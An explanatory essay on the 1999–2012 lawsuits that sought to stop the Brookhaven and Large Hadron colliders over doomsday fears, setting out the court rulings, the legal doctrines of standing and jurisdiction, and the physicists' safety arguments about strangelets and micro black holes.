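# Lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider as a catastrophe risk, and what they teach courts about AI

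## The collider, the feared disasters and the legal ideas needed

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. In 2008, the year it first ran, private citizens asked courts in Hawaii, Zurich, Cologne and Strasbourg to stop it or limit its power because they feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Similar fears had already led to two lawsuits over an American collider, in 1999 and 2000. All the suits failed, and the last of the European cases ended in 2012.

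In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the American law professor Eric Johnson explained why ordinary legal habits give courts so little help when someone claims that a lawful project has a tiny, disputed chance of ending the world. A judge who errs on the side of caution suspends a great scientific project, possibly for years, over a danger that most physicists dismiss, but wrongly trusting the physicists would mean the destruction of the planet. The judge cannot check the calculations, and the experts who could are poor neutral witnesses because each of them fears either for a career or for everyone's life. Johnson expected that climate change, genetic engineering, nanotechnology or "artificially intelligent machines" might one day put a real doomsday case before a judge.

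### The machine and its owner

The collider is a ring of superconducting magnets 27 kilometres around and about 100 metres below ground. The magnets steer two beams of protons in opposite directions at almost the speed of light. Where the beams cross, some of the protons collide, and detectors the size of large buildings record the debris. Physicists built the machine to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted. They also hoped to find signs of dark matter and extra dimensions of space. In July 2012, CERN's scientists announced that they had probably found the Higgs boson.

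Collision energy matters in the lawsuits. Physicists measure it in teraelectronvolts (TeV). One TeV is roughly the energy of a mosquito in flight, but in the collider it is concentrated in a single proton. The designers planned for 7 TeV in each beam and therefore 14 TeV in a head-on collision, seven times what the strongest earlier machine, the Tevatron near Chicago, could reach. CERN planned to raise the energy in steps, so a plaintiff could ask for a limit on the energy instead of a shutdown. By February 2010 the highest collision energy CERN had reached was 2.36 TeV. The collider can also run with the nuclei of lead atoms in place of protons. Johnson notes that critics feared black holes from the proton collisions and strangelets from the collisions of heavy nuclei.

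CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, owns and runs the collider. It is an intergovernmental organisation, meaning that states created it by treaty and it has its own legal existence. At the time of the suits it had 20 member states, all European. Their delegates form its council, which decides most matters by simple majority, with one vote per state. The council appoints a director-general, who manages the laboratory from day to day. The United States helped pay for the collider but was only an observer, so its representatives could attend council meetings but not vote.

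Opponents of the collider tried suing both CERN and governments, but this arrangement made both unpromising targets. CERN controlled the collider, but treaties gave it immunity from the courts of France and Switzerland, where the machine stood. Governments were easier to sue, but each member state had only one of twenty votes, and the United States had none.

### What the plaintiffs feared

The fullest official list of the feared disasters is in the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The plaintiffs, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, described three ways the collider might end human life.

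One feared disaster involved strangelets. The protons and neutrons in ordinary atomic nuclei are made of smaller particles, quarks, of two kinds. Physicists have speculated about matter that also contains a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. A strangelet would be a small lump of this matter. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet that met a nucleus might convert it, grow, and go on to the next. The Hawaii complaint described a runaway fusion reaction that would eventually turn the whole Earth into one large strangelet. Johnson quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who described the result as "an inert hyperdense sphere about one hundred metres across".

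The micro black hole got most of the public attention. A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can leave it. Under the usual theory of gravity, no collider on Earth comes anywhere near the energy needed to make one. Some newer theories add tiny extra dimensions of space, which make gravity far stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, a collision at the LHC might just produce a microscopic black hole. A complainant before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court feared that such a black hole could in principle keep growing by drawing in the matter around it, and in her worst case would destroy the planet in less than five years (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, and argued that even a stable one would do no harm.

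A magnetic monopole is a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. Every magnet anyone has observed has both a north and a south pole, and cutting one in half makes two smaller magnets with two poles each. The plaintiffs feared that a collision might create a monopole, which would then make protons in ordinary atoms decay, one after another, until the Earth's matter was gone. A CERN theorist described this imagined process as "Pac-Man style".

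Opponents of the collider cited two more scenarios in the litigation, according to Johnson. In a vacuum transition, a collision would shift empty space into a more stable state, and the damage would spread to the whole universe. In a "bosenova", the liquid helium that cools the magnets would explode and destroy part of Switzerland and France. Johnson traced the bosenova idea almost entirely to one science blogger.

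In CERN's 2008 safety report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues considered vacuum bubbles, monopoles, black holes and strangelets and found no risk in any of them, chiefly because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in nature without visible disaster. The plaintiffs claimed that the collider might destroy the Earth, not that it certainly would. Sancho and Wagner conceded in their complaint that scientists held competing theories about what the collisions would do. The courts therefore faced a claim about possible harm, which the law treats quite differently from harm that has happened or plainly will.

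### Injunctions, jurisdiction and standing

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages, the more common remedy, would have been useless because the feared catastrophe would have left nobody to pay or collect them. But courts normally grant an injunction only when there is a legal wrong, and no law forbade anyone to switch on a collider. Johnson remarks that the case would have been easy if a world accelerator authority had existed and CERN had broken its safety rules. Without such an authority, each plaintiff had to look for another legal duty to rely on. In Hawaii, Sancho and Wagner used the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires an environmental impact statement, a study of the likely effects, before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. Johnson points out that even a win under NEPA would have brought only a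 pause while officials wrote the study. The German plaintiff relied on the state's constitutional duty to protect life.

The other difficulty was time, because a full trial can take years and the collider would have been running long before one ended. American law has the preliminary injunction for such situations. It lasts until the court has decided the trial, and a judge may hear the request as little as ten days after the defendant receives notice. According to Johnson, judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how badly the plaintiff needs protection in the meantime, and a strong showing on either point lowers what they require on the other. Some courts have also granted relief where the plaintiff raised "serious questions" and the balance of hardship tipped "sharply" in the plaintiff's favor. This test seems well suited to a doomsday claim, since almost nothing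 outweighs the loss of the Earth, but a judge must still decide which questions about particle physics are serious. German courts can make interim orders for similar reasons, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can order interim measures while an application is pending.

None of this applies unless the court has subject-matter jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a given kind of case. American federal courts have only the powers that the Constitution and Congress have given them, so a plaintiff who sues there must identify a source for the court's power and, if the defendant contests it, prove the facts on which it depends. The court separately needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant, and it could not assume it had that power over a defendant in Geneva.

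American courts also require standing, which concerns the plaintiff. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii, set out the three parts of this requirement in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Suppose a farmer sues a ministry for subsidising a chemical plant upstream.

- She must show an injury in fact, meaning a real or credibly threatened harm. Poison in her well would do, and so might a credible threat of it, but a speculative fear would not.
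- She must show causation: the harm has to come from the ministry's conduct and not from the independent choices of somebody outside the case, such as the plant's owner.
- Finally there is redressability. A win in court would probably have to cure or prevent the harm, which it would not do if the plant could carry on without the ministry's money.

If she fails on any one of them, the case is over, however bad the water is.

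The most important distinction in the collider cases is between dismissing a case and ruling on its merits. A ruling on the merits settles the dispute itself, here whether the collider is too dangerous to run. A judge who dismisses a suit for lack of jurisdiction or standing has not decided whether the collider is safe. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reported in February 2010 that none of the suits against the LHC had yet produced a decision on the merits. The distinction is less clear in the German proceedings, because a German court considering an interim order estimates the underlying claim's chances of success, which it can hardly do without some view of the evidence for the danger.

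### The cases, 1999 to 2012

Cartlidge gives the history of the two suits over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York. Johnson lists the European filings of 2008, and AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) covers the Münster judgment that ended the series. "Substantiation" in the table means that a complainant must explain coherently how the feared harm would happen.

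| Date | Place | Plaintiff | Defendant | Relief sought | Outcome | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed May 1999 | California | Walter Wagner | Brookhaven laboratory | Halt to the RHIC | Dismissal | No jurisdiction over events in New York |
| Filed 2000 | New York | Wagner | Brookhaven laboratory | Halt to the RHIC | Dismissal | California case still active |
| Filed June 2008 | Zurich, district court | Schröter, a German citizen living in Zurich | CERN | Halt to the LHC | Dismissal | CERN's immunity |
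| 29 August 2008 | Strasbourg, European Court of Human Rights | Goritschnig | Austria | Interim measures to suspend the LHC | Refusal of interim measures | No reasons given |
| 8 September 2008 | Cologne, administrative court | Schröter | Germany | Interim order that Germany press for a cap on collision energy | Refusal | Harm not sufficiently probable |
| 26 September 2008 | Honolulu, federal district court | Luis Sancho and Wagner | US Department of Energy, National Science Foundation, Fermilab, CERN | Injunction against operating the LHC | Dismissal | No subject-matter jurisdiction |
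| November and December 2008 | Münster, higher administrative court | Schröter | Germany | Same order, on appeal | Refusal | Harm not sufficiently probable |
| 18 February 2010 | Karlsruhe, Federal Constitutional Court | Schröter | Germany | Order that Germany act against the experiments | Complaint inadmissible | Lack of substantiation |
| 24 August 2010 | Ninth Circuit | Wagner | As in Honolulu | Reversal of the Honolulu dismissal | Dismissal upheld | No standing |
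| 16 October 2012 | Münster, higher administrative court | Schröter | Germany | Halt to CERN's experiments | Rejection of the claims | No evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports |

Accounts differ on whom the Strasbourg application targeted. The file title that Johnson cites names only Austria, but *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, a Science 2.0 blog post sympathetic to the critics, describes a complaint against CERN and its 20 member states.

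The table also makes the resistance look broader than it was, because Wagner and Schröter account for nine of its ten rows. Wagner had been objecting the longest. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed his letter raising the possibility of black holes at Brookhaven, and by then he had already gone to court in California.

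## 1999 to 2003: the first suits, against the Brookhaven collider

Wagner wanted to stop the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory built with money from the US Department of Energy. The RHIC smashes together the nuclei of gold atoms, each a cluster of 197 protons and neutrons. Physicists hoped the collisions would briefly melt the nuclei into a gas of free quarks, like the one that filled the universe in its first microsecond.

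Physicists had faced this kind of worry before the public dispute over Brookhaven. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California recruited a committee to consider whether its accelerator might create superdense matter that would swallow the Earth. The committee met for a day and a half in January 1978 and unanimously decided that it would not, partly because the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions. Few physicists saw the committee's one-page report, and when Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could not find one.

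### The letter and the alarm

In March 1999 *Scientific American* ran an article on the RHIC called "A Little Big Bang", which worried some readers. Wagner wrote to the magazine that, by his calculations, the collider lacked the energy to make a micro black hole, but that he might be wrong. He asked whether it was "for certain below the threshold". Frank Wilczek, a theorist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and later a Nobel laureate, replied in the July issue. He called the black hole scenario "incredible", but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the RHIC might produce strangelets, which he compared to ice-9, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" either. Johnson observes that the strangelet scare seems to have started with a physicist trying to calm fears about black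 holes.

By *Scientific American*'s own account, the exchange set off a wave of newspaper stories. On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* published "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", which quoted John Nelson, a physicist at Birmingham, as saying it was "astonishingly unlikely that there is any risk – but I could not prove it". In 2005 Kapusta showed the article to physicists on a boat on the Danube and said he did not know Nelson. A man on board shouted that he was Nelson and that the paper had misquoted him. Kapusta thought the quotation would hardly comfort a lay reader, but he ended his own article with nearly the same words about the LHC.

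### The suits in California and New York

Wagner filed his California suit about two months before Wilczek's reply appeared, so the strangelet scare cannot have prompted that suit. The New York suit followed in March 2000.

The New York court was in the right place to hear the challenge, but it dismissed its case in May 2000 because the California case was still active. In June 2001 the California court dismissed that case for lack of jurisdiction over events in New York. By then Brookhaven was already running the collider, which it had started the previous year.

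Both of the grounds that Cartlidge reports are procedural. They do not show whether either judge found the danger credible, what either thought of the scientific evidence, or whether Wagner could name a law that the laboratory was breaking. Neither case reached trial, so nobody cross-examined the physicists who said the RHIC was safe, and the only formal review of the danger was the one Brookhaven itself had ordered.

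### What the Moon and the supernovae ruled out

In July 1999 Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek to report on the disaster scenarios. They finished their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), by the end of September. They concluded that evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" every scenario. On 6 October the laboratory announced that there was no danger, in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

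Busza and three colleagues dealt briefly with black holes and vacuum transitions and gave most of their attention to strangelets. A strangelet would be dangerous only if it had a negative electric charge. Atomic nuclei are positive, so they would repel a positive strangelet, which would gather electrons and sit in the surrounding material like an unusual atom. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb the nearest nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process. They admitted that they knew of "no absolute barrier" to its growth.

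Strange matter would also have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, and a collision would have to be able to make one. The four thought each of these unlikely. A strangelet is cold and dense, while a collision between gold nuclei is extremely hot, and they repeated a comparison with producing an ice cube in a furnace. They considered these theoretical arguments sufficient, but because nobody could calculate the behaviour of strange matter exactly, they also turned to the cosmic-ray argument.

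Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains plenty of iron. Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place there in five billion years, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years at the RHIC. If ten years at the RHIC were likely to produce one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have produced about 10¹⁷ on the Moon, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

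To turn this into a probability, they had to allow for a difference between the two cases. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the collision products keep moving fast and may break up against the next nucleus. In a revised version of July 2000, the four therefore treated only one lunar collision in a million as a fair test, which left 10²² collisions. The Moon's survival puts the chance of a dangerous strangelet below about 1 in 10²² per collision. Multiplying that by the RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a total risk of less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion.

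The figure depends on two further assumptions: that iron makes strangelets about as well as gold does, and that collisions at lower energies are at least as dangerous as the RHIC's. The four had theoretical reasons for both. Without the second assumption, far fewer cosmic rays count as evidence, and the bound weakens to one in 100,000. Without either, the Moon provides no bound.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, based their argument on supernovae because they saw a possible gap in the lunar argument. The RHIC's two beams meet head on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and enter the surrounding iron or concrete intact. Theory did not favour this, but if strangelets formed only in this way, those made on the Moon would all be moving at nearly the speed of light and would break up.

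The three theorists, who worked at CERN, looked instead at cosmic rays that collide head on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star, which they would then convert in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets raised that rate by half. This limits the chance of producing such a strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, and the risk over ten years of running to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. The limits would be the same even if a star took ten billion years to convert. If it took about a trillion years, the most pessimistic case that Dar and colleagues considered, the limit on the risk would rise to one in 500,000.

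This argument has a gap too. A strangelet that decayed within a second would never reach a star, but it might last long enough to start growing on Long Island. Busza and colleagues conceded this in their revision, and thanked the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent and Wagner, who was still suing the laboratory, for correspondence about it. They now wrote that, on worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They thought those assumptions contrived, and noted that evading the bounds "does not make dangerous strangelet production more likely". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, likewise accepted that such flaws did not affect the theoretical case.

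### Kent's arithmetic

Kent's more damaging criticism concerned what the bounds meant even if they were correct. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, about six billion at the time, to get the expected number of deaths. The table applies this calculation to both studies, using the revised lunar bounds.

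| Study | Assumption | Bound on risk over ten years | Bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues | Iron on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Busza and colleagues | Iron on iron, RHIC energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Busza and colleagues | Gold on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues | Stars convert quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues | Stars convert very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

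Kent wrote that no government would have authorised the RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists stood to learn. People who are averse to risk regard a small chance of an enormous loss as at least as bad as the certain loss of its average. A one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 120 deaths, so by this standard it is no more acceptable than 120 certain deaths.

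Kent also compared the bounds with a rule that regulators used. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site brought below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. The same caution about six billion deaths would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The main supernova bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, two million times higher. Kent then also counted the future generations who would never live, roughly 10¹⁷ people on his assumptions, which lowered the acceptable risk to 10⁻²² per year. He admitted this step was controversial.

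Both studies had also misdescribed their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Over that time, a maximum risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year adds up to one, so their data did not rule out a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed. In the original 1999 report, Busza and colleagues called a bound of only one in 10,000, for iron at RHIC energies, "a comfortable margin of error".

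Kent later guessed how four able physicists came to write that. If a catastrophe at the RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have been exposed to at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero, so its survival looks overwhelmingly reassuring. But if the risk at the RHIC is one in 10,000, the expected number of lunar strangelets drops to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size.

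After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the phrase, tightened the bounds tenfold and added a disclaimer: "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the original report. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old version.

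Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection has merit because the bound is the largest risk that the observations fail to rule out, rather than an estimate of the risk. A shortage of suitable cosmic rays therefore raises the bound without making the collider more dangerous. If the accepted theory is right, the true risk and the expected number of deaths are both zero.

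Kent agreed with all of this, but he argued that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. He seems to be right on that narrow question. The supernova evidence alone could not exclude a risk as bad as the 120 deaths, though that figure is not a forecast. The case for running the RHIC rested on the theory of strange matter, and neither group of physicists had quantified how far to trust the assumptions they drew from it.

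Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a different standard, under which a man-made risk would be tolerable if it were smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Kent put that natural risk at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per year. He was unpersuaded by the comparison, arguing that nobody could excuse a factory that killed 10,000 people a year by pointing out how many people die anyway.

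### The laboratory as judge of its own experiment

All four members of Marburger's committee had research grants from the Department of Energy, which also paid for the collider, and Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven. The American judge Richard Posner, who later attempted a cost-benefit analysis of the RHIC, doubted that scientists with these ties were disinterested. Kapusta defended the committee, saying that as far as he knew, the two experimentalists had never belonged to the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together before the report. He added that physicists enjoy finding fault with one another's work.

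Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome, wanted a second team assigned to try to prove the experiments dangerous. Johnson quotes his complaint that most colleagues he had consulted cared more about the "public relations impact" of their words than about objectivity. The CERN theorists had an interest of their own because their laboratory was planning to collide lead nuclei in the LHC. Their method gave those collisions a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller than the RHIC's, and they advised improving on it.

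Scientists often review their own field, and a regulator or a court can usually check their conclusions. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that almost nobody could do this for an experiment run by a US government agency. American regulators often step in when a private company's activities carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, but the Department of Energy could decide for itself what risk its collider might impose on everyone.

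Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent, blocks most suits against federal agencies. Congress has given partial consent in two statutes, but neither fits an experiment like this one. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows only money damages after the harm, never an injunction, and it exempts discretionary decisions such as whether an experiment is safe enough. The Administrative Procedure Act mainly covers how agencies make rules and decide cases. Its general provisions could support a challenge to a laboratory experiment, but they do not clearly provide for one, so a judge can easily decline it. Congress passed both laws in June 1946, before the public knew that the builders of the first atomic bomb had considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere.

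## 2001 to 2008: how physicists argued that black holes would be harmless

Brookhaven's reviewers could deal with black holes briefly in 1999 because, as far as anyone knew, no collider could make one. Gravity between single particles is so weak that, in Einstein's theory, two particles would have to collide at about 10¹⁶ TeV to form a black hole, hundreds of trillions of times the energy planned for the LHC. Wilczek's answer to Wagner depended on assumptions about gravity. Johnson points out that advances in string theory later undermined those assumptions.

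The new theories proposed tiny extra dimensions. Gravity normally becomes four times as strong when the distance between two masses halves. If there were two extra dimensions about half a millimetre in size, then below that distance it would become sixteen times as strong with each halving. It could then become as strong as the other forces at around 1 TeV, an energy within the LHC's reach. In *Discovering New Physics in the Decays of Black Holes* (2001), Landsberg calculated that the collider would in that case make about one black hole every second, and that each would quickly evaporate into about half a dozen particles.

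Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, looked through the theoretical papers and found none that treated the black holes as dangerous, mainly because they all assumed the black holes would evaporate. But Landsberg and a colleague had suggested using the collider to test whether black holes evaporate. Critics began to ask how anyone could rely on an untested theory for safety.

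### The case from evaporation

Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes lose mass. Pairs of particles appear near a black hole's edge, and when one falls in, the other can escape as radiation. A large black hole loses mass extremely slowly this way, but a microscopic one should vanish almost at once.

CERN's first safety report was the 14-page *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), it concluded that black holes would pose no threat because Hawking radiation would rapidly destroy them. CERN described its six authors as independent, although one of them, Peter Sonderegger, worked at CERN.

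A year later, Unruh and Schützhold, in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*, examined a known weakness in Hawking's derivation. If one traces the escaping radiation back towards the black hole's edge, its wavelength shrinks until physicists expect their present theories to fail. Hawking's calculation therefore uses the equations where they probably do not hold. Unruh and Schützhold changed the assumed behaviour of waves at these wavelengths and checked whether the calculation still predicted radiation. It did under three fairly general conditions. They also found counter-examples that did not seem artificial, and concluded that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question".

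William Unruh doubted that black holes were stable. In the abstract of a 2007 talk, he called Hawking's derivation of black hole radiation "nonsense" but the effect "almost certainly right", because similar effects appear in fluids, where physicists understand the short wavelengths. Still, CERN's safety case for black holes depended on Hawking radiation, which no instrument had ever been sensitive enough to detect.

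Johnson reports that CERN's management set up a second group in 2007 in response to questions from journalists and the public. Johnson counts all five members as CERN theorists, but the cover of their report lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. Another member, Michelangelo Mangano, was also working on a much longer study with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Giddings was one of the physicists who had first described the LHC as a possible black hole factory. The two studies appeared together in June 2008. The group took its conclusions about black holes from the longer study, so its report was hardly an independent check on Mangano's work. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* says that a committee of external scientists reviewed and endorsed the group's report.

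### Fast and slow black holes

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) began with the cosmic-ray argument. A cosmic-ray proton of 10¹⁷ electronvolts that strikes a stationary proton produces a collision as violent as the LHC's at full energy. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that much energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors over its planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced as many such collisions on the Earth as about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes would, and as many on the Sun as about a billion would.

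This count is enough for vacuum bubbles, since a bubble would spread wherever it formed, and for magnetic monopoles, which interact so strongly with matter that the Earth would have stopped them. Black holes are a harder case, as strangelets were, because cosmic rays create fast particles while beams that meet head on can create slow ones. Most black holes from the collider would still fly off into space, because the quarks inside the protons seldom meet with equal momentum. But a few might move at less than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second and remain on Earth.

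In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore asked which fast black holes the Earth would have stopped. A black hole made from two quarks would usually have an electric charge, and matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop a charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one with a mass of well over 100 TeV. (Physicists give particle masses in units of energy.) The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, which rules out any danger from charged black holes.

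A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity and would hit roughly one particle as it passed through the Earth. It would need about three million kilometres of rock to slow down, over 200 times the Earth's diameter, and the Sun could not stop it either. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore not evidence about whether stable, neutral black holes are dangerous.

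Giddings and Mangano doubted that stable, neutral black holes could exist. Anything that ordinary particles can create should be able to decay back into ordinary particles unless a conservation law forbids it, and they knew of no law that would stop a black hole from decaying. They expected it to last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. A black hole would also have to lose its charge, and the known way of doing so relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles failed, the black hole would probably stay charged, and the Earth would have stopped it. They knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole lost its charge but did not evaporate, but they assumed that this could happen and calculated the consequences.

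### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

A black hole can swallow whatever comes within its capture radius. Its mass M grows at the rate dM/dt = πr²ρv, where r is the capture radius, ρ the density of the surrounding matter and v the black hole's speed through it. At first the capture radius is smaller than an atom, and gravity has to overcome the electrical forces that hold each atomic nucleus in place. Later the black hole draws in many atoms at once, and the calculation treats the Earth as a fluid flowing into it.

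The growth rate depends heavily on the number of extra dimensions. In the simplest theories, the more extra dimensions there are, the smaller they are. If there are four or more, they are smaller than an atom, so gravity returns to its ordinary weakness before the black hole can reach whole atoms. If there are one or two, the strong gravity can extend much further. Giddings and Mangano chose assumptions that made growth as fast as possible in the Earth and as slow as possible in stars.

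| Extra dimensions | Fastest growth in the Earth | Type of star used as a test | Time to destroy such a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly curved | About 300,000 years | White dwarf | A few thousand years |
| 2 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarf | A few thousand years |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | White dwarf | At most 80 million years |
| 4 to 7 | About 100 billion years | Neutron star | About 10 million years |

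The Sun has about five billion years left as a normal star, so with three or more extra dimensions, the Earth would come to its natural end before the black hole did any harm. The first two rows are the worrying cases, and for these Giddings and Mangano used evidence from stars.

### What the survival of dense stars rules out

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star that has used up its fuel. It has about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, so a black hole crossing it meets far more matter than it would crossing the Earth. Giddings and Mangano expressed the amount of matter along the path in grams per square centimetre. With one extra dimension, stopping the heaviest black hole the LHC could make takes 0.7 × 10¹⁵, and a white dwarf of the Sun's mass has 13 × 10¹⁵ along its diameter. With two extra dimensions, it takes 6.5 × 10¹⁵. With three, it takes about 20 × 10¹⁵, which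 only a heavier white dwarf has, but such a black hole would need more than 20 billion years to consume the Earth.

A strong magnetic field makes cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach a star, so Giddings and Mangano looked for white dwarfs that were massive, old and only weakly magnetic. They listed eight, including WD2159-754, which has about 1.17 times the Sun's mass and is some 2.5 billion years old. The composition of cosmic rays also matters, because a heavy nucleus divides its energy among many protons and neutrons. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, the least favourable case they considered, a suitable white dwarf would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. If those black holes were stable and able to consume the Earth before the Sun died, the star should have disappeared long ago.

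The two parts of the argument cover every case. If the strong form of gravity ends within 20 nanometres, a black hole grows too slowly to threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, such black holes would have destroyed old white dwarfs. Both apply if it ends between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

Neutron stars are far denser and would stop any of the black holes, but their magnetic fields are also far stronger. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. A cosmic ray might hit the ordinary star and make a neutral black hole, which would cross to the neutron star unaffected by its magnetism. They admitted that this part of the argument depends more on what cosmic rays are made of. This dependence matters less because they needed neutron stars mainly for cases in which the Earth was already safe.

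They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes. Ellis and colleagues adopted the result and added that measurements at RHIC had made strangelets look even less likely. By 2008 the safety case no longer depended on Hawking being right. But its basis had changed twice in nine years, and Johnson later used that history in his proposals for judges.

### Rössler's funnel and Plaga's glowing black hole

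Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen known for his work on chaos theory, denied that black holes could evaporate. He reinterpreted a standard solution of Einstein's equations so that a black hole's edge lay at the end of an infinitely long funnel. He argued that nothing could climb out of the funnel, and that a black hole could therefore neither evaporate nor have an electric charge. He expected one trapped in the Earth to grow faster and faster and destroy the planet within a few years.

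Two specialists in general relativity, Domenico Giulini and Hermann Nicolai, objected in 2008 that Rössler had only described the usual solution in a different way, which could not change how a black hole behaves. The infinite length comes from how he measured distance. In the standard theory, an object falling into a black hole crosses the edge in a finite time by its own clock. Johnson reports that two major journals rejected Rössler's work and that CERN's scientists never formally answered his papers. CERN did post comments on them on a website about its environmental record.

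Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, raised a more difficult objection because he accepted most of Giddings and Mangano's calculations. They had considered black holes that evaporate at once and those that never evaporate. Plaga's *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) described an intermediate case. He used a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a small black hole radiates very weakly, and more strongly as it grows.

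In Plaga's example, a slow black hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about one kilogram in a few milliseconds. Its radiation is then intense enough to push back the incoming matter, and it stops growing. It goes on converting about 17,000 tonnes of the Earth into radiation every year, at a power of about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a third of what the Earth receives from the Sun. Plaga expected global heating and earthquakes or, if the black hole stayed near the surface, the equivalent of a large nuclear explosion every second at CERN.

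Inside a white dwarf, such a black hole would give off about 10,000 times less energy than the star was already losing as heat, and it would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs did not show that the Earth was safe.

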